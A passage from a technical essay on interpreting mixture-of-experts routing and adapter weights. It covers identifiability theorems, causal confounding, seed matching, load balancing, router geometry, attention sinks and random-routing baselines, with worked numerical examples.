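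In the newest results on sigmoid gates, *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function*, Pham, Cao and colleagues (2026) study a classifier in which each expert is a logistic regression and the gate is a normalized sigmoid with an extra positive factor for each expert. They assume bounded inputs and parameters, distinct experts, certain reference parameters set to zero, and at least one gate that depends on the input. Under these assumptions, two models with the same predicted probabilities must have the same parameters, except possibly for the order of the experts.

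Even if the weights are unique, estimating them may take an unrealistic amount of data. In the paper, when exactly one of the model's experts fits a true expert, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. If the model has surplus experts and several fit the same true expert, the rate drops to $n^{-1/4}$, and halving the error takes about sixteen times as much data. The guarantee then covers only the sum of those experts' gate factors, not each one. With a softmax gate, a single true expert that ignores its input can make the error shrink more slowly than any negative power of $n$. Adding a temperature, a learned number that divides the scores, has the same effect on the standard sigmoid gate.

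Most of the assumptions behind these theorems fail in a large language model:

| Assumption | Results that use it | In a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Each target comes from one component, chosen with probability $g$ | All three | The layer adds the experts' vectors together, and later layers turn the sum into a prediction |
| The components belong to a simple, known family | All three | Each expert is a large feed-forward network that can compensate for changes in the gate |
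| The gate's scores are linear in the observed input | Jiang and Tanner; Pham and colleagues | The router's scores are usually linear, but in a vector that earlier layers have learned to compute |
| The true experts all differ, and for Jiang and Tanner the fitted ones do too | Jiang and Tanner; Pham and colleagues | Nobody knows how many distinct experts the text would need, so some may be surplus |
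| A model of this form produced the data | All three, if the weights are to describe the phenomenon | People wrote the text for their own purposes |

*On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (2024) calls it impractical to assume that data come from a Gaussian mixture of experts. To get closer to real networks, it studies a model that returns only the weighted sum of its experts' outputs. This analysis needs a stronger condition on the experts. Constant experts such as Low and High are not even linearly independent, because High's output of 6 is three times Low's output of 2.

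Even where the right weights are unique, training has to find them. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that it can for idealized data that fall into clusters. In *Guided by the Experts* (2025), a "teacher" network with known experts generates the data and a "student" learns from them. The student expert that starts out most similar to a given teacher expert takes over its role, so which student expert gets which of the teacher's roles depends on chance.

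The linear router and the shape of the experts may still restrict the weights in a language model a great deal, so none of this proves that the weights are arbitrary. But no theorem guarantees that they are restricted, so someone who relies on the weights needs to test them.

### Identifying a mixture is not identifying a cause

Even unique and correct weights can give the wrong answer to a causal question. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Sood and Shah, 2026) illustrates this with insulin. Insulin lowers blood sugar, but patients on higher doses may have higher blood sugar because the type of diabetes affects both the dose and the response. If the data don't record the type, a mixture model might recover it as a hidden group.

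Suppose half the patients have type P, and their blood sugar averages 6 on a low dose and 5 on a high dose. The other half have type Q and average 10 on a low dose and 9 on a high dose. Doctors prescribe the high dose to 20% of the P patients and 80% of the Q patients. A gate that sees only the dose should give Q a weight of 0.2 for low doses and 0.8 for high ones. The predictions are $0.8\times 6+0.2\times 10=6.8$ for the low dose and $0.2\times 5+0.8\times 9=8.2$ for the high dose, which are the correct averages for the patients who received each dose. Someone who compares them would conclude that the high dose raises blood sugar by 1.4, although the average is 1 lower on the high dose within each type.

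To find the effect of giving everyone the high dose, the mixture needs different weights. Let $u$ be the hidden type, $a$ the dose and $y$ the blood sugar:

$$p(y\mid a)=\sum_u p(u\mid a)\,p(y\mid a,u), \qquad p(y\mid do(a))=\sum_u p(u)\,p(y\mid a,u)$$

The gate estimates $p(u\mid a)$, the share of each type $u$ among patients on dose $a$. The causal calculation uses $p(u)$, the share among all patients, which is 0.5 for each type. Average blood sugar is then 8 on the low dose and 7 on the high dose, so the high dose lowers it by 1.

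This correction depends on knowing that the type of diabetes influences the dose. If the dose were randomly assigned and changed which group a patient belonged to, the same mixture would imply that a high dose did raise blood sugar by 1.4. Nobody thinks insulin changes the type of diabetes, but we may have no such background knowledge about a group that a router has formed.

The gap remains even when the components come from experiments. In *Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions*, Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler (2024) studied data from experiments such as gene editing, where some edits miss their target. They proved that an algorithm can separate the mixture into its components in a linear model with Gaussian noise, but the components alone aren't enough to tell which variable each intervention changed. Identifying those variables requires a further assumption, and recovering causal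 graphs raises other problems.

### Several classes from one population

Psychologists have long argued about a similar mistake with growth mixture models, which sort people into latent classes, or hidden groups whose members develop in similar ways. The estimated share of each class is a mixture weight. In *Distributional Assumptions of Growth Mixture Models*, Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran (2003) simulated a single population with skewed measurements, and the usual statistical criteria still favored several classes.

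This happens because each class in such a model has a bell-shaped distribution, and two bell curves can approximate a skewed curve better than one can. The theorem of Yakowitz and Spragins still holds, since a mixture of bell curves has unique weights. But the simulated people had no classes, so the weights here describe how to approximate a skewed curve with bell curves.

*Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, a reply by Muthén, discusses new statistical tests for the number of classes and recommends checking them against outside evidence. Its example uses students' progress in mathematics from grades 7 to 10 to predict who would drop out of high school. Such a prediction can show that a class is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the class is a distinct group. Students below an arbitrary cutoff on a continuous scale of achievement would probably also drop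 out more often than those above it.

Bauer's later *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) went further, arguing that in many cases there are probably no real classes and the model is dividing up a continuum. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) describe an interpretation in which the classes are much like the bars of a histogram, and note that researchers often want to treat them as literal groups. Experts could divide a continuum in the same way. If one expert handles easy arithmetic and another handles hard arithmetic, difficulty may still vary gradually across the data.

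### Retrain, match and compare

The practical test is to train the model several times with different random seeds, which change the initial parameters and usually the order of the data. If the runs predict equally well but route differently, the data and training method didn't determine the routing.

Since expert numbers are arbitrary, the experts have to be matched before anyone compares them. One way is to run two models on the same new texts and count how many tokens each pair of experts shares. These are invented counts for 1,000 tokens, with one expert per token:

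| | Run 2, expert 1 | Run 2, expert 2 | Run 2, expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, expert 1 | 50 | 310 | 40 |
| Run 1, expert 2 | 260 | 30 | 10 |
| Run 1, expert 3 | 20 | 40 | 240 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total. Here it pairs expert 1 with 2, 2 with 1, and 3 with 3, and the two runs agree on 810 tokens, or 81%. If the runs had routed independently with the same expert sizes, that matching would give about 34%, so a report should include both figures. With many experts, the algorithm will find some agreement even in pure noise, so it is safer to match the experts on half the texts and measure agreement on the other half. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the same kind of table and algorithm to match experts between neighboring layers of one model.

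*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) matches experts by their parameters instead. It first pairs the experts of two models, then reorders the neurons within each pair, since those have no fixed order either. This method needs no texts, but it only compares what the experts compute. Someone making a claim about routing will also want to compare the tokens routed to each expert.

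One-to-one matching can understate agreement. If run 2 splits the tokens that one expert handled in run 1 between two experts, only one of those two can be the match. A useful supplement, which requires no matching, is to measure how often pairs of tokens that share an expert in run 1 also share one in run 2.

Agreement on the top expert can also be misleading. In the opening example, Low has the largest weight on every input in one version, and High does in the other. Matching experts by top choice would pair Low with High and show perfect agreement, although Low's weight falls as the target rises and High's weight increases. Matching them by how their weights vary would pair High with High, and the correlation would be perfect even though the two weights differ by 0.5 on every input. A report should therefore give both the correlation and the average difference in weight.

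*PRISM* (2026) applied such a check to a vision model that learns from several teacher models. After Hungarian matching, the same broad pattern of which experts served which teacher appeared with every seed. The division was sharp in the early and middle layers but more mixed in the deepest one. The agreement across seeds supports a claim about the broad pattern under this training method, but the comparison is qualitative, and a percentage would make it easier to judge.

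Most researchers can't afford to retrain a large language model even twice. They can instead train smaller versions, which gives weaker evidence about the large one, or limit their claim to the one model they have. Researchers can also compare attention heads across seeds, and some have measured how much attention weights vary. If the runs agree, the pattern is unlikely to come from the choice of seed, but it could still come from the architecture and balancing rules, which every run shared.

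## Look for training pressures that would produce the same pattern

Balancing rules are one of several training pressures that shape gating weights regardless of what the data describe. Each can produce a pattern that readers might mistake for a fact about the data.

| Pressure | Pattern it can produce | Sign that it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | No expert for a subject, or several experts that divide one subject | The pattern changes with the number of texts over which training evens out the load |
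| Similar hidden states | An expert for a subject | Texts on that subject by another writer go to other experts |
| Feedback between router and expert | A sharply specialized expert | The specialty appears early in training and differs between seeds |
| A format common to all the test texts | An expert that everything seems to need | Other kinds of text have other favorites |
| Token identity | An expert for code | The same tokens go to that expert in ordinary prose |
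| Weights that must sum to one | An important first word | The first token gets a large weight whatever it is |

### Load balancing

Without any correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get more training than the others, so the router comes to favor them even more. Developers usually prevent this by adding a load-balancing loss to the model's main loss. For $N$ experts, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write it as

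$$L_{\text{balance}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router's softmax gives that expert.

If a batch has 100 tokens, 90 of them code, and each token goes to one of four experts, perfect balance puts 25 tokens on each expert. Only 10 tokens aren't code, so every expert receives at least 15 code tokens, and the code can't all go to a single "code expert". If $P_i$ equals $f_i$, the loss is 1 under perfect balance and about 3.25 if one expert takes all the code while the other three split the rest evenly. If the same 90 code tokens are in a batch of 360, one expert can take all of them while the others take 90 tokens each, and the loss is still 1.

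Whether an expert can specialize in code depends on how many texts the balancing loss covers. According to Qiu and colleagues, most open-source training software computes this loss separately on each processor's part of the batch, which may contain only a few texts, often from one source. When they trained models this way, no expert's selection frequency on code or mathematics exceeded 0.15, and the frequencies hardly differed between subjects. When they balanced over the whole batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics.

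The wider balancing also improved predictions. In the smallest model, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.17 to 8.04. A control run that balanced over a small number of tokens drawn at random from the whole batch also reached 8.04, so the improvement came from the variety of the tokens, not their number.

Some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, balance expert use mainly without an auxiliary loss. The software adds a correction to each expert's score, as in Kimi K3, and after each training step it raises the correction slightly for underused experts and lowers it slightly for overused ones. This method is just as sensitive to the number of texts it balances over. Qiu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.52 with four texts and 8.08 with 512.

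Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, studied the same question with Wikipedia articles in eight languages, chosen for their different scripts. Their models had 32 experts and ran four per token, so each language could have four experts to itself. They measured an expert's specialization as the share of its tokens that came from its most common language. Across 98 configurations, balancing over more texts let experts be more specialized and more evenly used, while the choice among four balancing methods made little difference.

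The lack of an expert for a subject is therefore weak evidence that the subject has no patterns of its own. Mixtral's routers treated biology and philosophy almost alike, but two proposed explanations concern how the model was built and trained rather than the subjects themselves. Qiu and colleagues think narrow balancing partly explains such results. *OpenMoE* (2024), a report on an early open mixture-of-experts model, suggests instead that Mixtral's developers built its experts from one ordinary network, so the experts started out nearly identical.

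Balancing can also create distinctions. In the batch of 100 tokens, the router has to divide the code among four experts. If it separates the beginnings of lines from their ends, someone may report several specialties within code. In Kimi-VL, the balancing correction was associated with more vision-only experts, so we can't safely assume the direction of the effect.

### Similar hidden states get similar experts

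The router's scores come from the hidden state, the vector that reaches the layer for each token. Usually the router just multiplies that vector $h$ by a matrix $R$. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that this simple step explains specialization. For any two tokens,

$$\|Rh_1 - Rh_2\| \le \|R\|\,\|h_1 - h_2\|$$

where $\|R\|$ is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Similar hidden states must get similar scores, and so mostly the same experts, although a tiny difference can decide which expert takes the last place. The paper proves a tighter version, which depends mainly on the directions in which hidden states vary most.

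The researchers checked this on pairs of tokens from 16 web texts, in the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, but pairs with very different hidden states sometimes did too. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but this result supports only "sufficient".

Different hidden states can get the same router scores because, with 64 experts, the scores depend on at most 64 directions of a hidden state that may have 2,048 entries. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, found in six models that routers put most weight on the entries that were already largest. The top 2% of entries alone predicted a token's first-choice expert with 38–78% accuracy, compared with 1–4% for random entries. An expert's specialty may therefore depend on whichever entries happen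 to be large in the hidden state.

Balancing further restricts which similarities the router can use. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a part $\mu$ that all tokens share and a part $\xi$ that differs between them, so the scores are $R\mu + R\xi$. If $R\mu$ is (3, 0, 0, 0), the shared part alone gives the first of four experts a weight of 0.87. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for small scores and a simplified loss, that balancing pushes the entries of $R\mu$ toward equality. Equal entries, such as (3, 3, 3, 3), cancel in the softmax, so the shared part no longer affects the routing. In a batch of only code, the shared part includes whatever marks the text as code, which may be why narrow balancing prevents code experts. The paper doesn't test that explanation by training models.

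It does report the expected suppression in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with a balancing loss, and no such suppression in two models trained without one. But the developers of those two models also used a different optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the optimizer.

Routing could still track domains, because the hidden-state geometry it responds to can itself depend on the domain. Every linear router reflects the geometry of its hidden states, even one that separates law from medicine perfectly, so that fact alone isn't evidence against an expert that specializes in law. In the paper's data, a web text and a mathematical text usually had less similar hidden states than two texts from the same source, and texts with more similar hidden states used more similar experts. The subtitle's limited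 claim that routing does "not necessarily" reflect domain expertise seems right.

Geometry matters for these claims because a hidden state encodes much besides the domain. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions by 60 models to 30 competition math problems and ran the texts through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the busiest experts that together handled 80% of the tokens. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was about 60% when different models solved the same problem, and roughly the same when one model solved different problems. It was much higher when one model solved the same problem repeatedly, so changing the writer altered the routing about as much as changing the problem did.

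That is a good reason to doubt an "expert for number theory" found in one model's solutions. It is weak evidence about broad domains, since every text was competition mathematics. The 60% overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the lists were, because two random lists each containing three quarters of the experts would overlap by about 60%.

Routing may also depend on text the model has yet to generate. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to process two prompts, an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon, but the routing diverged once the model was generating its answer to the question. The researchers suspect that during the prompt, late layers already encode the opening of the answer, which hardly varies in this model. When they kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially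 on answers. Anyone who counts expert use on prompts alone could wrongly conclude that the other 20 experts do nothing.

### Feedback between router and expert

Chance can also start a specialty. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, worked out what one token does to the router and to an expert that processes it. Let $r_i$ be the row of the router's matrix that scores expert $i$, and let $w_{i,k}$ be row $k$ of a matrix that the expert applies to its input. The gradients of the main loss are

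$$\nabla_{r_i} L = \gamma_i\, h, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}} L = \delta_{i,k}\, h$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers. Under plain gradient descent, both rows therefore move along the same line, the direction of the hidden state $h$. Experts that didn't run get no gradient from that token, and neither do their rows in the router. (Common optimizers rescale the updates, so in practice the directions match only roughly.)

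Suppose random starting values give expert A a score of 0.01 on a legal token and expert B a score of 0, so only A runs. If A's output helps lower the loss, the update might raise its score on similar tokens to 0.11, while B's stays at 0. The same update makes A slightly better at legal text. The next legal token goes to A by a wider margin, and after thousands of steps A may be the only expert that has been trained much on such text. With another seed, B could have become the legal expert instead. An early advantage doesn't always last, though. If A's output had raised the loss, its score would have fallen and B might have received the next token.

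Ahrac and colleagues looked for traces of this shared history in three large models. Experts responded more strongly to tokens for which the router had given them a higher score. But when they compared chosen with unchosen experts on the same tokens, the difference was clear only in OLMoE. In Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was close to zero on one of the two measures.

They also built a router with no learned weights. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has received, and each new token goes to the experts with the most similar averages, after a correction for load. In a billion-parameter model, this raised perplexity by only 2.6%, from 15.01 to 15.40. Much of what a router learns may therefore amount to grouping new tokens with similar earlier ones. This procedure will divide any collection of hidden states into groups, even if the data have no natural groups.

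Routing also seems to settle early. *OpenMoE* compared its training checkpoints and found that tokens such as "ed" kept almost exactly the same experts, even after its developers cut the share of code in the data from 52% to 20%. It explains that sending a token to an expert that hasn't been trained on it would raise the loss, which pushes the token back to its old expert. Qiu and colleagues recovered only about half of the improvement in perplexity when they switched from narrow to wide balancing a tenth of the way through training, and a third when they switched halfway through. These results show that early routing persists, but only comparing runs with different seeds can show how much of it was due to chance.

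A balancing loss interferes with the feedback because it sends a gradient along $h$ to every row of the router, including those of experts that didn't run. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models from the same starting values, one with a balancing loss and one with corrections only. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. They conclude that the loss reduces specialization. The similarity alone doesn't establish this, because adding the same vector to every row can raise their similarity but adds the same number to every score, which leaves the softmax unchanged. The differences between the rows would also have to shrink.

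### Experts that run for nearly everything

An expert that is heavily used on legal text may be heavily used on all text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, searched three models for such experts using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. In each layer, they kept the experts that ranked among the top few by average weight in more than 80% of the domains, then selected those with the best combination of high and stable ranks. This "standing committee" had one to five experts and received up to 70% of a layer's total weight. In a layer with 64 experts, each expert's equal share would be 1.6%.

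"Standing" may be too strong a word, though. By default, the researchers recorded the routing only at the last token of each text. Multiple-choice questions often end with the same words whatever the subject, which could make the routing look more uniform than it is. When they repeated the analysis on web texts in ten languages with one of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a few experts again dominated. But in 6 of the 14 layers they list, the exam and web texts had no committee member in common. Some experts did dominate in both, such as expert 60 in layer 10, which was the only member each time.

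In each of the three layers the paper highlights, removing the committee from that layer alone cut that model's correct answers from 39% to 12% or less. The paper acknowledges that it didn't systematically compare this with removing other experts. The committees clearly matter for answering exam questions, but it is unclear how much of that drop any equally large disruption would have caused.

Narrow test material can make expert use even more uneven. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, had a Qwen3.5 model write 851 programs in response to the same request to sort a list of numbers. The model has 256 experts per layer and runs eight per token, so with equal use each would run at about 3% of positions. In layer 14, one expert ran at 67% of positions and another never ran. Neither figure is a good guide to how much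 the model would use those experts on a contract or a poem.

### Routing by token identity

*OpenMoE* also found an expert, number 21, that appeared to specialize in code and mathematics. The tokens it received most often included "=" and the line break, which are common in both. More generally, the model seemed to send each token to the same few experts regardless of context.

Routing that depends only on the token can look like routing that depends on the subject. For example, an expert might receive 80% of all "=" tokens and 5% of all other tokens, regardless of the text. If "=" makes up 6% of the tokens in code and 0.1% in news, the expert receives 9.5% of code tokens and 5.1% of news tokens. It appears to specialize in code, although the router only distinguishes "=" from other tokens. Comparing "=" tokens across the two kinds of text would reveal the mistake, because the expert receives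 80% of them in both.

Later studies found that context affects routing more than *OpenMoE* suggested, especially beyond the first layers. Hayashi and colleagues compared the sets of eight experts that ran at matching positions in different programs. When both positions had the same token, the overlap fell from 0.71 in the first layer to 0.49 in layer 14. When the tokens differed, the overlap rose from 0.10 to 0.22. They conclude that context dominates in the middle layers, but even there the overlap was about twice as high for identical tokens. Their programs came from a single request, so these numbers may not apply to other text.

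Ye and colleagues followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of a Qwen3 model. The colons took visibly different routes depending on whether they introduced a list or quotation, separated hours from minutes, or marked a type in Python code. In all six of their models, the part of the hidden state that affects routing contained little information about token identity in the middle layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick saw a similar change in gpt-oss-20b, where "apple" used mostly the same experts in everyday and programming contexts in the first layer, but shared fewer experts between them in later layers. They suspect that *OpenMoE*'s model had too little training. *OpenMoE*'s plots also show only one layer by default, which may matter, although its developers reported no significant differences across layers.

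Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, compared many places where a model produced the same marker, such as the one that ends an answer. The routing still varied with the problem, and at another marker it varied with whether reasoning effort was low, medium or high. They recorded the routing while the model was predicting the marker, before it processed the marker as input. The result therefore shows that the chosen output doesn't determine the routing, which is a different claim from *OpenMoE*'s.

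Token types still matter in deeper layers. *Self-Routing* (2026) counted the tokens that each expert received most often over 4.5 million positions and found stable groups, such as punctuation, function words and numbers, from the middle layers onward. Token type and subject can both influence routing in the same layer, so a claim about subject needs a comparison of the same token across subjects at the layer in question.

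### Attention sinks

In many language models, some attention heads give much of their weight to the first token, whatever it is, much as a router may always use the same expert. Such a token is called an attention sink. A likely cause is the softmax, which forces a head's weights to sum to 1 even when the text contains nothing that the head responds to. The head can put the excess weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero with little effect on the output. For example, a first token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the output, while the other tokens, which share the remaining 0.1 and have values of about 2, add about 0.2.

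The first token can also have an extremely large hidden state. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that this produced outliers when they compared pairs of tokens, so the first token can distort averages over a short text.

If the softmax is the cause, heads should have less need for a sink when their weights can sum to less than one. Adding 1 to the denominator would allow this:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

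With this rule, all the weights approach zero when all the scores are very negative. A low total weight would then indicate that the head is nearly inactive, which the ordinary softmax does not show.

In a model with the ordinary softmax, a large weight on the first word needs an extra check. If a film review opens with "Dull" and that word gets a weight of 0.6, the reason may be its meaning or its position. Putting a neutral word in front of it would help tell which.

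## Compare learned weights with uniform, random and assigned ones

A pattern in the learned weights may not affect a model's performance, even if no training pressure explains the pattern. Researchers can test this by replacing the learned weights with uniform, random or assigned ones and measuring performance again. If it doesn't drop, the model's performance didn't depend on the learned pattern. Researchers run the same test on attention, usually by making the weights uniform.

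The learned routing pattern may be informative even if a model with random routing predicts text just as well. For example, an observer could use expert 12's weight to recognize legal text.

What a replacement shows also depends on whether the model gets a chance to adapt to it.

| Replacement | What it means if performance holds |
|---|---|
| New weights in a trained model, with no further training | This model doesn't rely on its learned weights |
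| New weights, followed by more training | Other parameters can make up for the loss |
| Fresh random weights at every training step | The components don't need a consistent division of the inputs |
| A fixed random rule throughout training | A consistent division is enough, and the router needn't learn it |
| Weights set from known labels throughout training | The learned division is no more useful than the labels |

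### Averaging adapters

The clearest results come from adapters. *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* (Caccia, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) studies Polytropon, a method that trains a small inventory of LoRA adapters on many tasks at once. A learned table has a row for each task and a column for each adapter, and training pushes each entry toward "on" or "off". The method divides a task's entries by their sum, so a task that uses two adapters gives each a weight of 0.5. Every input from that task gets the same weights.

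Polytropon averages the adapters' thin matrices separately and then multiplies the averages. With weights $\alpha_i$, the correction to the frozen layer is

$$\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i B_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j A_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\alpha_j\, B_iA_j$$

For two adapters with weights of 0.5, this gives $B_1A_1$, $B_2A_2$, $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$ a coefficient of 0.25 each. Half of the total goes to $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, which belong to neither adapter, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that an adapter supplies half of the correction.

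Caccia and colleagues also introduced multi-head routing, which splits the matrices into blocks and learns separate weights for each block. A task can then take one block mainly from one adapter and the next block mainly from another.

They tested both methods on new tasks from a benchmark called T0, with only a few examples to learn from. For each new task, the full methods tuned the adapters and a new row of weights. The averaged versions discarded the weights, merged all the adapters equally into one, and tuned that. These are the scores with the language model T5-XL:

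| Method | Routing during multi-task training | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | None | 66.0% |
| Random routing, then averaging | Random adapters for each example | 66.0% |
| Polytropon | Learned | 68.0% |
| Polytropon, then averaging | Learned | 67.8% |
| Multi-head routing | Learned | 69.1% |
| Multi-head routing, then averaging | Learned | 69.1% |

Learned routing helped during the first phase, since random routing with the same inventory did no better than a single adapter. By the second phase, the weights were no longer needed. Scores varied by about a point between seeds, so even the advantage of learned routing over a single adapter is fairly modest.

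Without further tuning, the averaged multi-head adapters scored 48.0% on new tasks, compared with 56.5% for the single shared adapter. After 1,000 more training steps on the original tasks, they reached 58.0%. With a larger model, T0-11B, the untuned average beat the single adapter, 63.5% to 61.2%. Whether adapters depend on the weights they were trained with seems to vary between models.

Learned weights can also be useful on their own. With the adapters frozen, tuning only the multi-head weights gave 68.3% on the few-shot tests, nearly as good as tuning everything. So the averaging result doesn't show that the weights carry no information about a task.

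Caccia and colleagues attribute the benefit of routing to less interference between tasks. When tasks share parameters, an update that helps one can harm another. They measured this by the cosine similarity between different tasks' gradients, which is higher when the tasks need similar updates. This similarity was higher with multi-head routing than with Polytropon or a single adapter. Since they compared only a few methods and didn't vary interference by itself, the evidence for this explanation is correlational. If the explanation is right, a task's weights may partly reflect which tasks could share parameters without conflict during training. Two tasks on the same subject might then use different adapters because they needed incompatible updates.

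### Whether mixture weights measure relevance

People often assume that the adapter with the largest weight is the most relevant one. Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, derived weights that don't work this way. They wanted to merge several adapters into one classifier that works on every task. A classifier's margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If $C_{\text{pre}}$ is the original model's smallest margin on its own data, and $C_i$ is adapter $i$'s smallest margin on its task, the best weight is

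$$\alpha_i = \frac{C_{\text{pre}}}{C_i}$$

If $C_{\text{pre}}$ is 2, two adapters with margins of 4 and 1 get weights of 0.5 and 2. Each adapter is the relevant one for its own task, but the one with the smaller margin gets four times the weight so that the other doesn't dominate the merged model. Doubling the size of an adapter's correction would double its margin and halve its weight, leaving the merged model unchanged.

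The derivation assumes linear classifiers and tasks whose inputs point in nearly perpendicular directions, so that each adapter hardly affects other tasks. Xu and colleagues also tried the rule on ordinary networks, using average margins. Across six benchmarks, it retained an average of 93.32% of the separately tuned models' accuracy. A plain average of the adapters retained 92.94%, and the other four methods retained between 92.87% and 93.15%. When such different weights work almost equally well, good performance is little evidence that any one set measures something real about the tasks.

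Other methods try to measure relevance by comparing each input with what the adapters were trained on. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) passes the input's hidden state through every adapter and records the direction of the correction each adapter produces. It compares this with the average direction on 20 examples from the adapter's own task, then uses the similarities to pick and weight three adapters. On a benchmark of 48 tasks, this scored 13.3 points higher than ranking adapters by the size of their response. A strong response is therefore a poor sign of relevance, at least in that setup.

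Similarity wasn't a complete guide either. With LLaMA-2-7B, the mixture averaged 50.2, while using only the adapter trained on each task averaged 58.2. Withholding that adapter from the mixture lowered the average only to 47.7. The paper notes that with a larger model, the mixture beat the task's own adapter 70 to 66 on one science exam, ARC-Challenge. But each task has only about 50 questions, so the difference is about two questions.

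Relevance may also change from layer to layer. D Souza and colleagues compared the tasks' average directions in each layer and found no groups of related tasks that persisted throughout the network. Performance was lowest when they forced all layers to use the same adapters. Averaging an adapter's weight across layers would hide such differences.

To test whether the weights matter once the adapters have been chosen, researchers can give the same adapters equal weights. Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, did this for weights based on the similarity between an input and example questions from each task. Their scores are percentages of what each task's own adapter achieves:

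| Model and available adapters | Equal weights | Similarity weights |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, own adapter included | 96.7 | 101.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, own adapter withheld | 89.9 | 88.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, own adapter included | 96.8 | 98.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, own adapter withheld | 86.3 | 86.8 |

Similarity weights clearly helped only when the task's own adapter was available, probably because they could then concentrate on it. Among adapters for other tasks, the precise weights seem to have contained little useful information about which adapters would help most. The method worked about as well when an algorithm clustered the example questions, so it did not need human task categories.

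*LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) found a more consistent advantage for unequal weights. Its method weights 20 adapters by the size of their responses in the model's last block. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, it beat equal weights in all five groups of tasks, by 0.6 to 4.4 points. The weights also rose with the similarity between an input and an adapter's training task. But when the model had to sort words alphabetically, the method consistently chose adapters trained on Wikipedia biographies. Lee, Das and colleagues interpret these as general-purpose adapters, and acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that the adapters it chooses are relevant.

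An adapter's performance on a task is a more direct measure of its relevance. Dhasade and colleagues match adapters to tasks by running them on up to 200 labeled examples of each task. When they withheld a task's own adapter but tested the others on examples of that task, the score with LLaMA-2-7B rose from 88.4 to 92.7. A claim that an adapter is relevant should rest on such a test, since a large weight can have other causes.

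### Random and hashed experts

In mixture-of-experts models, "random routing" can mean two things. A router that draws new random parameters at every training step sends the same token to different experts each time. A router that keeps its initial random parameters has learned nothing, but like any linear router it sends similar hidden states mostly to the same experts, so its choices still carry information about the input.

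*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) compared a learned router with frozen routers and constantly changing ones. Frozen routers did almost as well as the learned one when each layer had its own, while constantly changing routers did worse. According to the paper, the layers before a frozen router can adapt to it. If the router happens to send vectors with a large third entry to expert 12, earlier layers can learn to give legal text a large third entry. Expert 12 could then specialize in law even though the router never changed.

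*Self-Routing* removes the router and uses some entries of the hidden state as the experts' scores. This remained competitive with a learned router, even with randomly chosen entries, but fully random routing was substantially worse. A consistent link between input and expert seems to matter more than separate learned router parameters.

Replacing the router after training is a harsher test, because the experts have already adapted to certain inputs. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) put random routers into trained image models, and performance dropped quickly as the routers were randomized from the first layer to deeper ones. The paper concludes that the tokens' paths are far from meaningless. This is compatible with the success of frozen routers, because an expert can depend on the kind of inputs it was trained on even if chance determined which ones it received.

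*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports a larger set of comparisons, which seemed to suggest that routing hardly matters. The study trained small language models, with 76 to 84 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. Each layer had 1,024 tiny experts. The router turned a token's hidden state into a vector of 64 numbers and chose the experts whose learned reference vectors, or centroids, had the highest cosine similarity to that vector.

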